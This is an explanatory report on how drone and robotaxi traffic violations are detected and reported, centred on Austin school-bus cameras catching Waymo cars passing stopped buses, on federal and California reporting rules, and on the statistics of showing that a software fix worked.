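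Radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes, so it can detect a drone that transmits nothing. But small drones are hard to detect because they reflect little. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so the detection range is proportional to the fourth root of how strongly the object reflects. If a drone reflects a thousandth as much as a light aircraft, a radar that can detect the aircraft at 50 km can detect the drone at only about 9 km. Buildings and hills can also hide a low-flying drone, and birds can produce similar echoes.

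Radar isn't exact either. At a distance of 3 km, an error of half a degree in direction shifts the measured position by 26 metres. Comparing the radar position with the drone's reported position would expose a 300-metre error, but probably not a 20-metre one. Radar also can't identify the operator, so it works best alongside remote identification. A radar track with no matching broadcast could be a bird or a drone with a failed transmitter, so someone would need to check what it is.

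### The cameras on Austin's school buses

A robotaxi doesn't file a plan with an outside service that checks its position. In Austin, Texas, the school district found Waymo's violations because all 519 of its school buses had cameras, according to School Transportation News. The cameras record vehicles that pass while the bus's stop arm is out, and the registered owner gets a citation by mail.

Austin ISD checked its footage for robotaxis only after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo passing a stopped bus, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Its bus drivers had reported nothing. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the district released videos of 19 violations that occurred between 19 August and 14 November 2025.

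In its recall filing, Waymo blamed the mid-September software release, but the district's count of violations starts in the first week of classes in August. Some of Waymo's cars in Austin may have received the release early, or the first violations may have had another cause.

The footage also made it possible to check whether Waymo's fix had worked. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, the district's lawyers told Waymo that five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when the company had assured them that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

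The last of those five violations was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the fix, so they don't show that the completed fix failed. Later violations are better evidence that it did. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* mentions one on 1 December, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The NTSB reports another on 14 January.

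That makes six violations in about five and a half school weeks, excluding the usual Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays, or about 1.1 a week, compared with 1.5 before. Waymo told FOX Business that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance", but these numbers are too small to confirm it. Even if the rate had stayed at 1.5 a week, there would have been about a 28% chance of six or fewer violations.

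Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, said about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. "The Waymos were not learning," he told The Texas Tribune (2026). But a whole fleet passes many more buses than one driver does, so their repeat citations aren't comparable.

Comparing Waymo's share of the violations with its share of the traffic would be fairer. School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or roughly 3,500 in half a school year, and Waymo's 25 would be about 0.7% of those. The published accounts don't give Waymo's share of the traffic passing stopped buses. If it were 0.7%, its cars would pass illegally at the average rate, and if it were 0.1%, at seven times that rate.

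### Police, passengers and the company

Few roadworks have a camera that automatically records every car entering a closed lane. Police officers saw the Waymo that tried to get around a traffic break in San Francisco, and a passenger described his car speeding through roadworks. But officers can't watch every road, and an empty robotaxi has no passenger to report a violation.

The company can see the most, because it can search data from its whole fleet. Waymo's engineers found the school bus fault while analysing a rise in such events. But the company decides what to search for, and software that fails to recognise a road closure may not flag the recording for review. Engineers could catch these cases by comparing the cars' recorded routes with the road authority's list of closures.

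Outside records can also prompt a regulator to act. Four days after the Austin letter, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating during school pick-up and drop-off times and whether it had a fix (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

### Must a company report a violation if nobody crashes?

Under federal reporting rules, regulators usually don't learn of a violation unless it contributes to a crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report crashes, which it defines as physical impacts that cause or allegedly cause damage, injury or death. It also counts a crash between other road users if the automated car contributed to it. Companies must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to the hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle is towed, or a vehicle hits someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist.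 They report less serious crashes monthly.

Waymo's 11 closed-lane events in October and November 2026 involved no collisions, so this order would not have required the company to report them. The public learned of them in other ways, including through a recall. Companies have a separate duty to report safety defects, but it doesn't require them to list every violation.

The order runs for three years from April 2025. In a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA decided to leave the order unchanged for now and sought routine approval from the White House budget office to continue collecting the reports. The agency also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

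NHTSA rejected requests to include near misses in reporting because they would add to companies' work. It also prefers a definition that doesn't depend on a company's judgement. This second objection is reasonable for near misses, since people can disagree about what counts as one. It is much weaker for operating limits, because a video usually shows clearly whether a car drove past an extended stop arm.

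In April 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that go further than the federal order. Companies must send the state the same crash reports even if the federal order ends. Each quarter, robotaxi companies must also report how many miles their cars drove and each time a driverless car got stuck in a traffic lane and needed a person to move it. The first quarterly reports were due by 30 September, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

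Since 1 July, police in California have been able to issue a notice for a suspected traffic violation by a driverless car, whether or not it crashed. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can then demand details of every similar incident, including video and the software version.

This covers violations without a crash, but only after someone outside the company has noticed one. The DMV's list of required reports doesn't include violations that only the company knows about:

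| What happens | Federal report | California report for a robotaxi service |
|---|---|---|
| A crash sends someone to hospital | Within five days | Within five days |
| A car gets stuck in a lane and needs a person to move it | None | Quarterly |
| A car enters a closed lane without a crash and an officer issues a notice | None | Within 72 or 24 hours |
| The same, but only the company notices | None | None unless the DMV asks |

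The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says that the notices carry no set penalty. It also says police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may not know if a company fails to forward one to it. The regulation partly solves this by requiring officers to send a copy of any notice they issue outside a traffic stop. Extending that requirement to every notice would be a simple improvement.

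### How many clean hours does a fix need?

After a fix, a company may report that its vehicles have had no more violations. How much this proves depends on how long they have been operating. If violations happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of none in *n* hours is:

P(no violations) = e^(−rn)

The 95% upper bound is the violation rate *r* at which the chance of seeing no violations in *n* hours falls to 5%. That gives *r* = ln(20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that the rate is below one per 10,000 hours, a company needs about 30,000 hours without a violation. If one violation occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the company needs about 47,000 hours in total.

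Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has had no citations since March. If that is true in Austin and the district's cameras are still running, about 20 school weeks had passed without a citation by early November 2026. Applying the same rule to weeks would give an upper bound of 3/20, or 0.15 a week, which is a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. Waymo's claim is compatible with NHTSA's finding that most of the violations it counted came after the fix, because they could have happened between November 2025 and March 2026.

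The calculation also assumes that someone notices every violation. If outsiders notice a fifth of them, 30,000 hours without a report show only that the true rate is below one per 2,000 hours. Austin's record is valuable because its cameras probably catch most violations. A city without cameras might have just as many violations and no reports.

The hours also have to be driven in comparable conditions. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis running ten hours a day collects 30,000 hours in three days. But if the cars spend one hour in 1,000 near roadworks, only 30 of those hours test whether they stay out of closed lanes.

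A new type of road creates a similar problem, because city driving is little evidence of how a car responds to a closed lane at 65 mph. Suppose a company has logged 29,000 hours without a violation on city streets and 1,000 on freeways. The upper bound on the violation rate is one per 10,000 hours for all driving combined, but one per 333 hours for freeways alone.

A software update weakens the evidence too, because the earlier hours tested a different program. If the 30,000 hours cover three releases of 10,000 hours each, the latest release alone has a bound of one violation per 3,333 hours. Engineers can combine the hours from all three only if they have good reason to think the updates didn't affect the relevant behaviour. Whether an update affected it is hard to judge, as Waymo's school bus fault showed.

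Having to collect evidence from zero after every update would discourage companies from releasing useful fixes. They can recover some of the evidence by replaying recorded encounters through the new software before release. For example, Waymo could replay every recorded encounter with a stopped school bus and check that the car remains stopped. This would catch the return of a known mistake, but it can't show what the new software would do in situations the fleet has never recorded.
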